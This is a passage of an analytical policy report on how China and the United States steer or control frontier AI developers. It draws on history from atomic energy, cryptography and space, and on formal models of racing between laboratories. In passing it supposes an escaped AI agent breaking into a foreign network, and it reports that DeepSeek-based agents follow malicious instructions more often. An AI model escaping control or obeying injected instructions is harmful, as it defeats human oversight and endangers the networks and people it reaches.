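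The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has less need to seize a company because it already has many other ways to direct one. It calls the Chinese system "state steering".

### The instruments

Companies must pass a government review focused on safety and preventing abuse before launching a generative AI service, according to Huang and Li's *China Weighs Limits on the AI Models American Companies Love*. Since 16 October 2026, companies have also had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting certain AI technologies. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed the procedures for releasing models openly and authorising their use abroad, according to a state-media post described in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). MiniMax confirmed that its registration covered some unreleased models, Lianhe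 Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* reports.

Private shareholders also need the state's consent to sell a Chinese AI developer to a foreigner. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a startup that makes AI agents and had moved from China to Singapore. The commerce ministry examined the deal, the state planning commission led a security review, and the companies had to undo the purchase. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the October rules in effect codify this case, since they cover any transfer of listed technology to a foreign owner or controller.

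Direction through party channels is harder to document. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* notes that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met President Xi Jinping at a symposium in February 2025. Such a meeting gives a founder good reason to listen to later requests from officials, although it is not itself an order.

Computing power gives the state another hold over developers. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that by April 2026 Beijing had issued guidance to limit developers' use of foreign chips, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had promised to run more of their models on domestic ones. The agency that supervises the largest state-owned companies is pushing them to invest in computing, support open-source work and form industrial groups around AI. The latest five-year plan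 also provides for the government to buy and lease computing services. A developer that trains on a state-owned company's machines needs that company's goodwill, even if the developer is privately owned.

This control is weaker at the frontier. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) reports that Chinese engineers said Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Developers therefore still train their leading models largely on foreign hardware, which they access through partners outside China.

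State procurement rewards companies that follow official priorities. Shanxi 100 Trust, which sells computers built on Huawei chips, is the only wholly private member of an official programme to replace foreign information technology. In 2025 it won one of the largest military contracts for tools that use DeepSeek's models. The government also sets standards. In early November 2026 the planning commission announced that it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers.

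All this lets Beijing compel cooperation, but it is harder to compel good research. The Cairo Review points out that Chinese policy documents raise concerns about pay, researchers' ability to move between companies and institutes, and support for private firms. A nationalised laboratory could have all the state's computing power and still fall behind if its best people left.

### What the military gets

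The same article contends that China's AI laboratories, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, have not become deeply involved with their country's military industry, as far as the evidence shows. Procurement records cast some doubt on this claim.

McFaul and Bresnick, analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), have studied thousands of AI-related procurement documents from the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Some are requests for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba or iFlytek, a company known for speech recognition. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber training range that could work with DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack". In August another unit wanted DeepSeek for translation, flight-path analysis and image comparison. Other requests were for DeepSeek to help command groups of unmanned vehicles and to support propaganda.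 CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* also describes requests for software to support targeting decisions.

However, a tender shows only what a unit wants to buy. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had fulfilled a 2024 tender for robot dogs that scout together, according to Taipei Times (2025).

Contract awards are better evidence of who does the PLA's AI work. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) analysed 2,857 AI-related awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Military-civil fusion is Beijing's policy of using civilian companies and universities to modernise the armed forces. State-owned companies and defence-linked research institutions made up 11 of the top 15 contract winners. Companies that report no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either of those groups, but their contracts were worth about $170,000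 on average, compared with $747,000 for state-owned companies.

Only one of these nominally private companies, iFlytek Digital, won as many as 20 contracts. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek until 2021, and its owners after the separation included iFlytek executives. Its contracts come closest to contradicting The Cairo Review, although iFlytek is not usually counted among the handful of leading Chinese developers.

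The data ends just before DeepSeek became famous in January 2025. The Jamestown Foundation found dozens of procurement documents from later that year in which the PLA sought tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts, but these were firms like 100 Trust that build systems around the models, not DeepSeek itself.

The PLA may not need DeepSeek's help to use its models, because anyone can download the weights. Recorded Future (2025) judges that the PLA very likely uses models from Meta and OpenAI for intelligence work too. The PLA's use of a company's model does not by itself show that the company works for the PLA.

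The Cairo Review's claim therefore holds up in a narrow form. These records do not show DeepSeek or Alibaba working as closely with the military as Anthropic's engineers have with the NSA, though classified contracts would not appear in them. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a PLA unit with its own copy of DeepSeek's weights can use the model without negotiating a contract, whereas the Pentagon had to negotiate one with Anthropic. DeepSeek also cannot switch off or change the unit's copy. The unit already has much of what Memorandum 11 tells American agencies to obtain from their suppliers.

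An army that uses a model without its developer's help also has to do more of the work of making it safe, because it must find and correct the model's faults itself. Chinese military researchers have warned, for example, that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes gives unstable tactical advice, including "over-aggressive target assignments".

### Why a controlling state allowed open weights

Beijing lets companies publish model weights, even though nobody can withdraw them after release. In Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, the China specialist Graham Webster reasons that the government already had the regulatory power to stop open releases. If it did not use that power, its officials were presumably not worried enough about the security risks.

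They also had good reasons to want open models. Liang told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) says open release partly makes up for this by letting developers around the world improve Chinese models. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their hardware to a model once they have its weights. Government offices, banks and the armed forces can run it offline on secret data, without depending on a foreign supplier that could cut them off.

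Foreign users give Beijing influence as well. In July, 29 countries became founding members of a Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which promises developing countries better access to AI. Cheap open models also benefit China by spreading AI through its factories, logistics networks and robots, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026).

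Developers also had commercial reasons to publish their model weights. A product director at Zhipu (Z.ai) said that American customers "just don't accept your API" when it comes from a Chinese company, so Zhipu had to publish its weights to enter that market. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and the Chinese government has allowed both strategies.

China is good evidence that a state can direct AI developers without making them work in secret. But a state that controls a developer does not necessarily control its models. Beijing can put pressure on Moonshot, but Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July, so neither can now decide who uses the model or for what.

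### The tightening of 2026

Beijing began to reconsider foreign access to China's most advanced models during the summer. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported in July that the commerce ministry had led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting that access. Huang and Li add that officials were considering whether to make laboratories delay some releases and whether to restrict foreign investment in them. Meanwhile, Xi still told an audience in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness" (quoted in Webster, *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?*, 2026).

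On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of export controls. The ministry said it wanted to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describe the main categories:

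| Treatment in the draft | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Export banned | Models trained on the state's "core data"; AI that writes and disguises malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems; high-performance agents for use in such systems |
| Licence needed | Weights, source code and other core technology of the most advanced models; some AI tools for finding software flaws |
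| Simpler or automatic licence | Exports involving open-source AI; models that a Chinese company runs in its own data centres abroad |
| Not covered | Technology that is already public; access through an API or web application |

As ChinaTalk reads the draft, a model counts as advanced if it meets any one of three tests. The first is 10^26 training operations, the same figure California uses. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached it by 20 October. The second is 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Four Chinese models had passed that. The third is a world top-ten ranking on measures such as performance, safety or usage. The Straits Times mentions a further condition, that the developer trained the model on "important data", which could narrow the rule considerably.

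A developer could avoid the parameter test by building a model just under 2 trillion parameters, or by publishing a larger one before the rule takes effect. The top-ten test is harder to plan around, because rankings disagree and a model could qualify on one narrow measure. Still, Chinese developers could read the proposed thresholds and had a month to comment on them, while American developers face a classified threshold and an unpublished framework.

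The list was still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), though the registration requirement already applies. Thorbecke's *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models, but is not doing so.

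Some developers have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have weaker offensive hacking skills, and that Alibaba introduced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. The draft may not explain these changes. Moonshot released its model only a week after the ministries published the draft, so it had probably decided earlier, and Alibaba had kept top models closed before, apparently for business reasons. At the Shanghai conference in July, laboratory leaders said the government had not pressed them to close their models. In such a system, it is hard to tell whether a company is making its own decision or guessing what officials will soon want.

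### How close China is to a takeover

The Cairo Review concludes that China is further from formal nationalisation than many American analysts assume, but closer than the United States to working control. It lists five developments that could lead Beijing to take harder measures:

- A developer becomes indispensable and resists the state's guidance, especially on military or security uses.
- A model causes a serious safety or political incident.
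- China faces a war or acute crisis, perhaps over Taiwan, or sanctions that threaten its access to computing power.
- American or allied laboratories reach a dangerous capability while China depends on private companies whose incentives differ from the state's.
- Developers come to rely on offshore computing or foreign capital in ways that Beijing cannot accept.

Several of these have already happened in part. Developers train frontier models on offshore chips. Anthropic built a model it considered too dangerous for general release. In October researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Beijing has so far responded to its worries about AI with registration and proposed licences. The Cairo Review had predicted in June that tighter licensing and limits on foreign access would come well before any seizure. The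 events of the autumn support that prediction, though a war over Taiwan would test it much harder.

China requires a review before launch, which the United States only requests. But there is no sign that China has done anything to a leading Chinese model as abrupt as the Commerce Department's June directive. China's power is greater in that it has a wider range of instruments and rarely needs to use the harshest ones.

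### How each country reads the other

Chinese analysts cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override national security. They also point to the Anthropic engineers working inside the NSA. The Cairo Review gives other reasons for Chinese suspicion, including a former NSA director's seat on OpenAI's board and American executives' habit of comparing AI to nuclear weapons.

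Many Americans see China's AI developers as effectively nationalised, but a serious security weakness in DeepSeek's models is not evidence that the PLA directs the company. *Red Lines*, an American assessment of seven leading Chinese developers, describes threats that are "concrete and, in several cases, immediate". It finds that agents built on DeepSeek are 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions.

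The US defence department keeps a list of "Chinese military companies" and may not contract with them directly. From 30 June 2027 it may not buy goods or services that they produce either, as Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) explains. When Washington added more companies to the list, China put export controls on 10 American entities and restricted 46 American companies in government procurement. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM (2026), called the American listings "egregious". In July American officials threatened sanctions over distillation, and in a statement translated by Sinocism (2026) the ministry accused Washington of "weaponizing" technology.

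The United States and China each have good reason to think that the other's military uses commercial AI models, but such use doesn't mean that the military runs the companies that make them. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon while its engineers helped the NSA, and the PLA can use DeepSeek's models without asking DeepSeek.

Acting on this misreading can also make it come true. McFaul and Bresnick argue that limiting China's access to American chips would slow the PLA, because it relies on models from commercial laboratories. They are probably right, but the same limits would affect every Chinese developer, including those with no military business, and would give Beijing one of the reasons The Cairo Review lists for taking firmer control of them.

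By October the US and Chinese governments had made progress on a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. Such a system could help if, for example, an escaped American AI agent broke into a Chinese network and Beijing had to decide within hours whether the NSA had sent it.

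## What atomic energy and other technologies show

American AI executives often compare their technology with nuclear weapons. The comparison tends to imply that the armed forces end up controlling any technology that could decide a war. Atomic energy is the obvious test of that prediction. The US Army controlled the technology first but lost it to a civilian agency at the start of 1947, and the armed forces then spent twenty years regaining control of part of it.

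### An army project staffed by civilians

General Leslie Groves took over the American atomic bomb project in September 1942. By mid-1944 his organisation, the Manhattan Engineer District, was spending $100 million a month. Private companies did much of the work. DuPont ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, and Union Carbide ran one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

But the army did not get the laboratory it wanted. It had planned to run Los Alamos, where scientists would design the bomb, as a military laboratory staffed by scientists commissioned as officers. According to a history by the US Department of Energy, the physicists Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi thought a military environment was bad for research and were reluctant to join. Groves then promised in writing that the laboratory would stay civilian through 1943. Bacher joined but said he would resign as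 soon as the army militarised it, which the army never did. Groves controlled the sites and the money, but even in wartime he had to bargain with the few people who could do the work.

### The campaign against the May-Johnson bill

A wartime committee set up by Secretary of War Henry Stimson drafted a law to govern atomic energy after the war, which reached Congress in October 1945 as the May-Johnson bill. The bill put atomic energy under a part-time board. Serving military officers could sit on the board and could also hold the two full-time posts, administrator and deputy administrator. President Truman asked Congress to pass the bill quickly. According to *The Manhattan Project*, Groves testified that only government control could prevent misuse, and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, found the bill acceptable, with some misgivings.

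Many scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge opposed the May-Johnson bill of 1945. It threatened up to ten years in prison for breaches of secrecy, and APS, the American physicists' society, recalls that many thought it endangered their whole discipline. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how they lobbied Congress, formed a national federation and complained that the House had held only one day of hearings. Truman withdrew his support before the end of the year. In December Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired a special committee on the subject, introduced a substitute bill.

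McMahon first proposed giving the military no control over the new commission, according to the Nuclear Museum. Groves objected to the weak security provisions and the small military role. As a compromise, an amendment by Senator Arthur Vandenberg created a Military Liaison Committee. The commission had to consult this committee on anything the committee considered military. If the officers disliked a decision, they could appeal to the secretaries of war and the navy, who could take the matter to the president.

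The White House order of June 2026 reverses these roles, since the NSA's director, a serving officer, makes the decision and only has to consult civilians.

### What "civilian" meant in 1946

The US *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which Truman signed on 1 August, put five full-time civilian commissioners in charge of atomic energy and gave their Atomic Energy Commission a monopoly that no AI regulator has come close to proposing. The Commission owned all enriched uranium and plutonium in the country, and every plant that could make enough for a bomb. Nobody could sell mined uranium without a licence from the Commission. The Act revoked, with compensation, patents that were useful only for making weapons or their nuclear material, and gave inventors 60 days to report new discoveries of that kind. The Commission could not license any commercial use until Congress had been in session for 90 days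 after receiving a report on it from the president.

The Act's secrecy rules were just as broad. "Restricted data" meant all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material or generating power from it, unless the Commission decided to release it. The definition made no exception for a private scientist's own calculations. Anyone who disclosed such data with reason to believe that it would harm the United States or help another country faced up to ten years in prison. The maximum rose to 20 years if they intended either result, and if they meant to injure the United States, a jury could recommend life imprisonment or death. The scientists had won the argument about who would sit on the Commission, but the penalties for deliberate leaks were harsher than the ten-year maximum in the bill they had fought. The Act also barred exchanging information with other countries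 on industrial uses until Congress declared that international safeguards were working. The bar applied even to Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

The Act encouraged civilian uses of atomic energy, but subject to the "paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". In *The United States Nuclear Weapon Program*, a draft history, the Energy Department historians Anders, Holl and colleagues (1983) conclude that this objective made weapons the new Commission's first priority.

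In April 1947 the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, told Truman that the country had about 13 bombs, none of them assembled. He gave the number aloud because the written report left it blank. Truman was shocked, and the Commission set about turning laboratory work into mass production. In October 1950 Truman approved an expansion costing $1.4 billion, as much as all the wartime plants had cost together, and another costing $4.9 billion followed in 1952. Under a March 1953 agreement, the Commission developed and built weapons to the Defense Department's specifications.

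Lilienthal had doubted that the military needed so many. He thought its requirements were arbitrary, and in 1949 he saw nothing in the evidence available to the Commission that justified a large increase. But the requirements were based on the war plans of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, so he was in a poor position to argue. A civilian agency has limited control over how much it builds when it fills whatever orders the military places and the reasons for them are secret.

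The same arrangement applied to AI would count as closed state control, even with no general in charge. The original arrangement did have some supervision, from a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the Act's sponsors had also created in Congress. The committee took its role seriously. In 1960, for example, its acting chairman, Chet Holifield, argued that the United States lost custody of a bomb once an allied aircraft took off with it. But these checks operated between branches of the government, largely in secret. Outsiders whom public law is meant to protect, such as people living near a plant or a test site, had very little information.

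### How the weapons passed to the military

The 1946 Act gave the Commission custody of finished bombs, which meant guarding, inspecting and repairing them. It also let the president order the Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces, which began asking for them almost at once. The fullest account is *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy).

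General Kenneth Nichols made the case for military custody of atomic bombs in 1948. He wrote that a chain of command should run unbroken from the president to the units that fight, and that a function with "two masters" leaves room for failure. He added that soldiers had to know a weapon well to trust it. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, thought the bombs were too complicated for the military to look after, and that the people who maintained them needed enough skill to see how to improve them. Truman sided with the Commission that July, during the Berlin blockade, and called custody "the proper function of the civil authorities".

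Both arguments reappeared in 2026. The Pentagon objected that a supplier such as Anthropic might interfere with a tool that commanders rely on, and the developers' best claim to control is still that they understand the product. In the atomic case, the claim of superior knowledge did not last long. The military trained its own technicians, and by 1950 one storage site had 11 Commission employees and about 500 military personnel, who did the inspection and maintenance because the Commission had nobody else. AI developers may keep their advantage for longer because they replace their models every few months, but an agency that employs cleared engineers and runs its own tests will eventually develop its own expertise.

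Custody then moved in steps:

| Year | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1950 | After the Korean War begins, Truman sends bombs without their nuclear cores to Britain and Guam, in military custody |
| 1951 | The Air Force receives its first nuclear cores, for storage on Guam |
| 1953 | President Eisenhower approves cores for more overseas sites and for aircraft carriers |
| 1955 | The military starts to receive hydrogen bombs, but the Commission keeps formal custody of any weapon above 600 kilotons |
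| 1959 | Eisenhower ends that exception for weapons already placed with the forces; the military now holds roughly four-fifths of the stockpile |
| 1967 | The Commission hands over the rest |

The Commission's official history, Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, describes the 1951 transfer as "a break in civilian custody of weapons". The Commission had little say in it. Gordon Dean, by then its chairman, learned of the military's request indirectly, and when he telephoned the White House he found that Truman had already decided.

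The rule for the largest bombs shows how civilian control can become a formality. The Commission began by posting civilian custodians to bomber bases and warships. This proved impractical at sea, so in 1956 it appointed the base commanders and ships' captains as its own custodians. A hydrogen bomb was then formally in civilian custody, even though the officer who might have to use it held it. By 1966 the Commission kept only about 6% of the stockpile, in stores that the military ran, and its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed giving that up too, which would save 36 posts and $293,000 a year. Missiles had also cut the time for a decision from hours to minutes, which left little time for a handover.

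The Defense Department's history was written by the side that won. It describes a bitter dispute that ended in "amicable harmony", and Wellerstein (2018), in *OASOD, “History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons”*, notes that the released version is heavily redacted. A historian on the Commission's side might have described the ending as attrition, but the sequence of presidential orders leads to the same outcome in either account.

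Still, custody did not give the armed forces full control of the weapons. The commentary *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that they could not use the weapons without the president's authority, although a president could delegate it in advance. From 1962 the government also fitted coded locks to American weapons in Europe, so that an officer could hold a bomb without being able to set it off. Production never returned to the military, and the Energy Department still handles it. On this reading, the nuclear path leads to armed forces that hold the finished product, while civilians make it and an elected president decides on its use.

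### Letting industry in

The US Congress loosened the government's monopoly eight years after creating it. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private companies build and own reactors under licence and gave them access to more information, though the government kept ownership of the fuel for another decade. It also kept the Military Liaison Committee and left the rules on making and holding weapons largely unchanged. A commercial industry therefore grew up alongside the weapons programme.

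The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. Congress did not separate the two jobs until 1974, when it created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A government that held shares in AI developers while licensing their models would have a similar conflict of interest.

### Two technologies that went differently

Governments long did most of the work in cryptography. In 1976 two researchers at Stanford, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published a way for strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. American law treated strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread around the world. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then closed the case without charging him.

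In 1993 the Clinton administration tried a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the government obtain the keys. Hardly anyone wanted to buy it, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the encryption while blocking the government's access. A federal judge in California ruled in 1996 that source code was speech under the First Amendment. By then banks and online shops needed strong encryption, and American software companies were complaining that they were losing sales to foreign rivals because of the export rules. The government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000.

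The NSA lost control over who could use encryption, even though it had the better mathematicians for much of this period. It could not recall a program that anyone could copy, and the businesses that needed encryption had more political influence than the hobbyists who had started the dispute. But the agency kept looking for ways around encryption, as documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed.

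The United States divided its space work between civilian and military agencies. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the army and the air force both wanted to lead the American response. Eisenhower and Congress instead created NASA, a civilian agency, in July 1958. The law gave NASA civil space activities, left weapons and defence to the Pentagon, and had the president settle disputes over which activities belonged to each. NASA publicised its successes and failures, while the CIA and the air force were building spy satellites under cover of a scientific programme. The National Reconnaissance Office, which took over such work in 1961, stayed officially secret until 1992.

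This division has lasted for nearly seventy years, mainly because the country paid for both programmes. Neither needed the other's approval to proceed. The two still overlapped. NASA's early astronauts flew on adapted military missiles, and the air force's requirements later helped set the size of the space shuttle's cargo bay. The open civilian programme did not make the secret one smaller or easier to see.

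Control of the internet moved away from the military. As Pyzyk recounts, its basic protocols came from research the Pentagon funded in the 1960s and 1970s, and the US government remained in charge of the master directory of addresses for decades. It handed that role to an international body in 2016. Strategic technology therefore has no general tendency to end up with the armed forces.

### Whether AI is on the nuclear path

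Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that governments eventually take charge of every dual-use technology that changes the balance of power, because of the nature of the technology rather than because anyone planned it. He sees the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic as part of this pattern. He also expects a classified branch of AI to split off permanently from the commercial one, with its own data and rules and with abilities that the public cannot measure.

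Grogan was writing in March 2026, and many developments since then fit his argument, including the classified threshold for dangerous models and the Pentagon's agreements for its classified networks. One of his premises was that open-weight models had already caught up with the best closed ones, but in October they still trailed in cyber capability. His related point holds up better. He argued that a government with its own copy of the weights need not depend on a supplier's policies, an arrangement close to what General Nichols wanted in 1948.

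The best objection starts from Pyzyk's point that the US government played no meaningful part in creating today's commercial AI systems, and that the companies hold the weights. In 1946 Congress only had to transfer property between public bodies. The Act required the president to hand the Manhattan District's plants, bombs and patents to the Commission, and there was no nuclear industry with customers and shareholders to object. To do the same with AI, the government would have to buy or take some of the most valuable companies in the world, and a president who tried it without Congress would face the precedent of the Supreme Court's ruling against Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

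The government can stop an AI developer without owning it, so Pyzyk goes too far in concluding that the technology companies hold the power because they could, at great cost, leave the country. Six weeks after he wrote that, a letter from the Commerce Department was enough to make Anthropic switch off its two newest models. But stopping a product is much easier than directing the research behind it, and the Atomic Energy Commission did both.

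The four technologies compare like this:

| | Atomic weapons, 1946 | Cryptography, 1990s | Space, from 1958 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Government | Companies, universities, hobbyists | Government | Private investors and customers |
| Where the knowledge sits | Government laboratories and their contractors | Published research, and the NSA | NASA, the military and their contractors | A few companies, and published research |
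| How easily others can copy it | With great difficulty | Almost for free | With great difficulty | Training is hard; copying the weights is easy |
| Civilian uses | Hardly any yet | Growing fast | Some, such as weather forecasting | Very many |

In its commercial and civilian uses, AI looks much more like cryptography than like the bomb. Reserving plutonium for the state in 1946 took little away from the public, because nobody outside the project had any use for it. Reserving the best AI models would take away a tool that hospitals, banks and software companies already use, and they would fight to keep it, as the banks fought for encryption.

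The row on copying is the most important, and for AI the answer differs between training a model and copying a finished one. Training a frontier model takes huge plants full of scarce equipment, as enriching uranium did, so a government can find and control them. No hobbyist can train one alone the way Zimmermann wrote PGP. A finished model, however, is a file that can be easily copied. The Commission's method of owning the material might work for chips, but it would not control weights that are already public.

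Stealing an AI model would also give a rival more than stealing the bomb's secrets did. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed secrets from the bomb project to the Soviet Union from 1942, and the Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949, three years after Congress wrote the death penalty into the Atomic Energy Act. Fuchs gave them knowledge, but they still had to make their own plutonium, whereas a spy who copies a model's weights has the whole model. The case for involving the security agencies is therefore stronger than the army's case was in 1945, and a single leak could end a monopoly on AI.

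The Pentagon has been trying to get finished AI models that nobody else can switch off, and it is mostly content to let companies build them. This resembles the custody of bombs more than the 1946 monopoly. But the Pentagon has eight suppliers and can download open-weight models without anyone's permission, whereas the generals of 1948 had only one possible supplier and the president could refuse them.

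## Whether a single project would be safer than several

In 1946 the US Congress put the country's atomic weapons work under one commission. Merging the American AI developers would be much harder, but supporters think it would make AI safer, since the merged project would have no domestic rival and the government could guard it closely. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by the research group Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine how a merger would affect racing, the theft of model weights and the concentration of power. They mainly conclude that nobody should be confident that a merger would help, and they tentatively guess that it would do more harm than good.

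### Racing at home and abroad

Hadshar and Davidson expect that merging Western AI companies into one project would reduce racing between them, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still race each other, and a regulator could restrain several companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, because companies scrutinise each other's models and publish safety research to look more responsible. For example, OpenAI recently decided to admit outside evaluators soon after Anthropic promised to do so.

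The effect on the race with China is much less certain. Pooling American computing power would probably speed up development, and a longer lead would give the United States more time to pause later. But China might merge its own developers in response, and might do it more efficiently. A single American project could also be bureaucratic and less inventive, and the goal of beating China could make a pause politically difficult. Hadshar and Davidson think the race would probably intensify.

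### A model of teams that cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the argument about rivalry mathematically. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

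A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, μ, determines how much skill matters. When μ is small, teams differ little in skill, and cutting corners is the easiest way to get ahead.

If the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, they all choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more than letting another team win, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The expected loss from the added risk of disaster is ε/*n*, because the team's safety level matters only if it wins. The gain equals the loss at *s* = μ/(*en*), where no team has a reason to change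 its safety level. The risk of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

With *e* = 1 and μ = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the risk is 50%. Five teams choose one fifth, and the risk is 80%. The paper's formulas for better-informed teams give higher figures:

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
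| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

Information about capabilities raises the risk because teams use it to decide when to cut corners on safety. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it cuts corners. When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners if the second team is close behind. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, except when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. A larger field then makes it less likely that the winner is a weak team that cut corners.

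Lower enmity (*e*) between teams reduces the risk. If *e* falls from 1 to 0.5 in the no-information case, the risk drops from 50% to zero with two teams and from 80% to 60% with five. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging.

The model provides little evidence about how safe a single project would be. In the model, a lone team has no rivals, so it chooses complete safety, which any team can achieve if it is willing to go slowly. A real project might not know how to make its AI safe, or might hurry because of a rival abroad. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, the model also assumes that a disaster hurts every firm equally. It leaves out theft and regulation, and it counts any AI that works as intended as a success, even if its owner uses it to seize power.

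### What a common rule could do without a merger

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares racing companies with companies that all have to follow one rule on speed. His model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Gan takes his starting point, in which three laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The figures are therefore useful mainly for comparing the arrangements with each other:

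| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing laboratories | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing laboratories | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing laboratories | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

In this model, each of *N* racing laboratories accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the total danger by at least *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π. The monthly discount rate is *r*, κ measures how much finishing earlier improves the odds of winning the market, and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. With three laboratories, the threshold is 8.3% a month. Under a common rule it is just *r*, or 0.25%, because no laboratory gains a lead by hurrying and the industry counts all the danger it creates.

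The formula also gives *r* when *N* is 1, so a merged project would have the same reason to slow down as separate companies under a common rule. Gan's model therefore gives no reason to prefer a merger to a speed limit the government can enforce.

Neither option would help as much if the government refused to wait. The 6% figure depends on taking almost six years, and Gan leaves foreign rivals out of the calculation. The White House Accord of September 2026 sets no speed limit, so in his model it does not slow the race. It could lead companies to spend more on safety, but even if every laboratory raised safety's share of its computing from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only to about 54%, because the laboratories would respond by racing faster.

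Companies might also slow down without a rule requiring it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger depends on how far the leading firm has gone beyond what safety research can handle. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one firm would do better by changing its plan, and the leader can profitably wait for safety research to catch up. In between, either outcome is possible.

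Secrecy makes such restraint harder, because a firm can build a hidden lead before its rival responds. The earlier result that information is dangerous seems to contradict this, but Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its safety level only once, so a team cannot react to a rival. Real developers watch each other for years and can speed up again if a rival cheats. Fudenberg and Koh's result is therefore the better guide here, and it supports requiring developers to disclose what their unreleased models can do.

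### Theft of the weights

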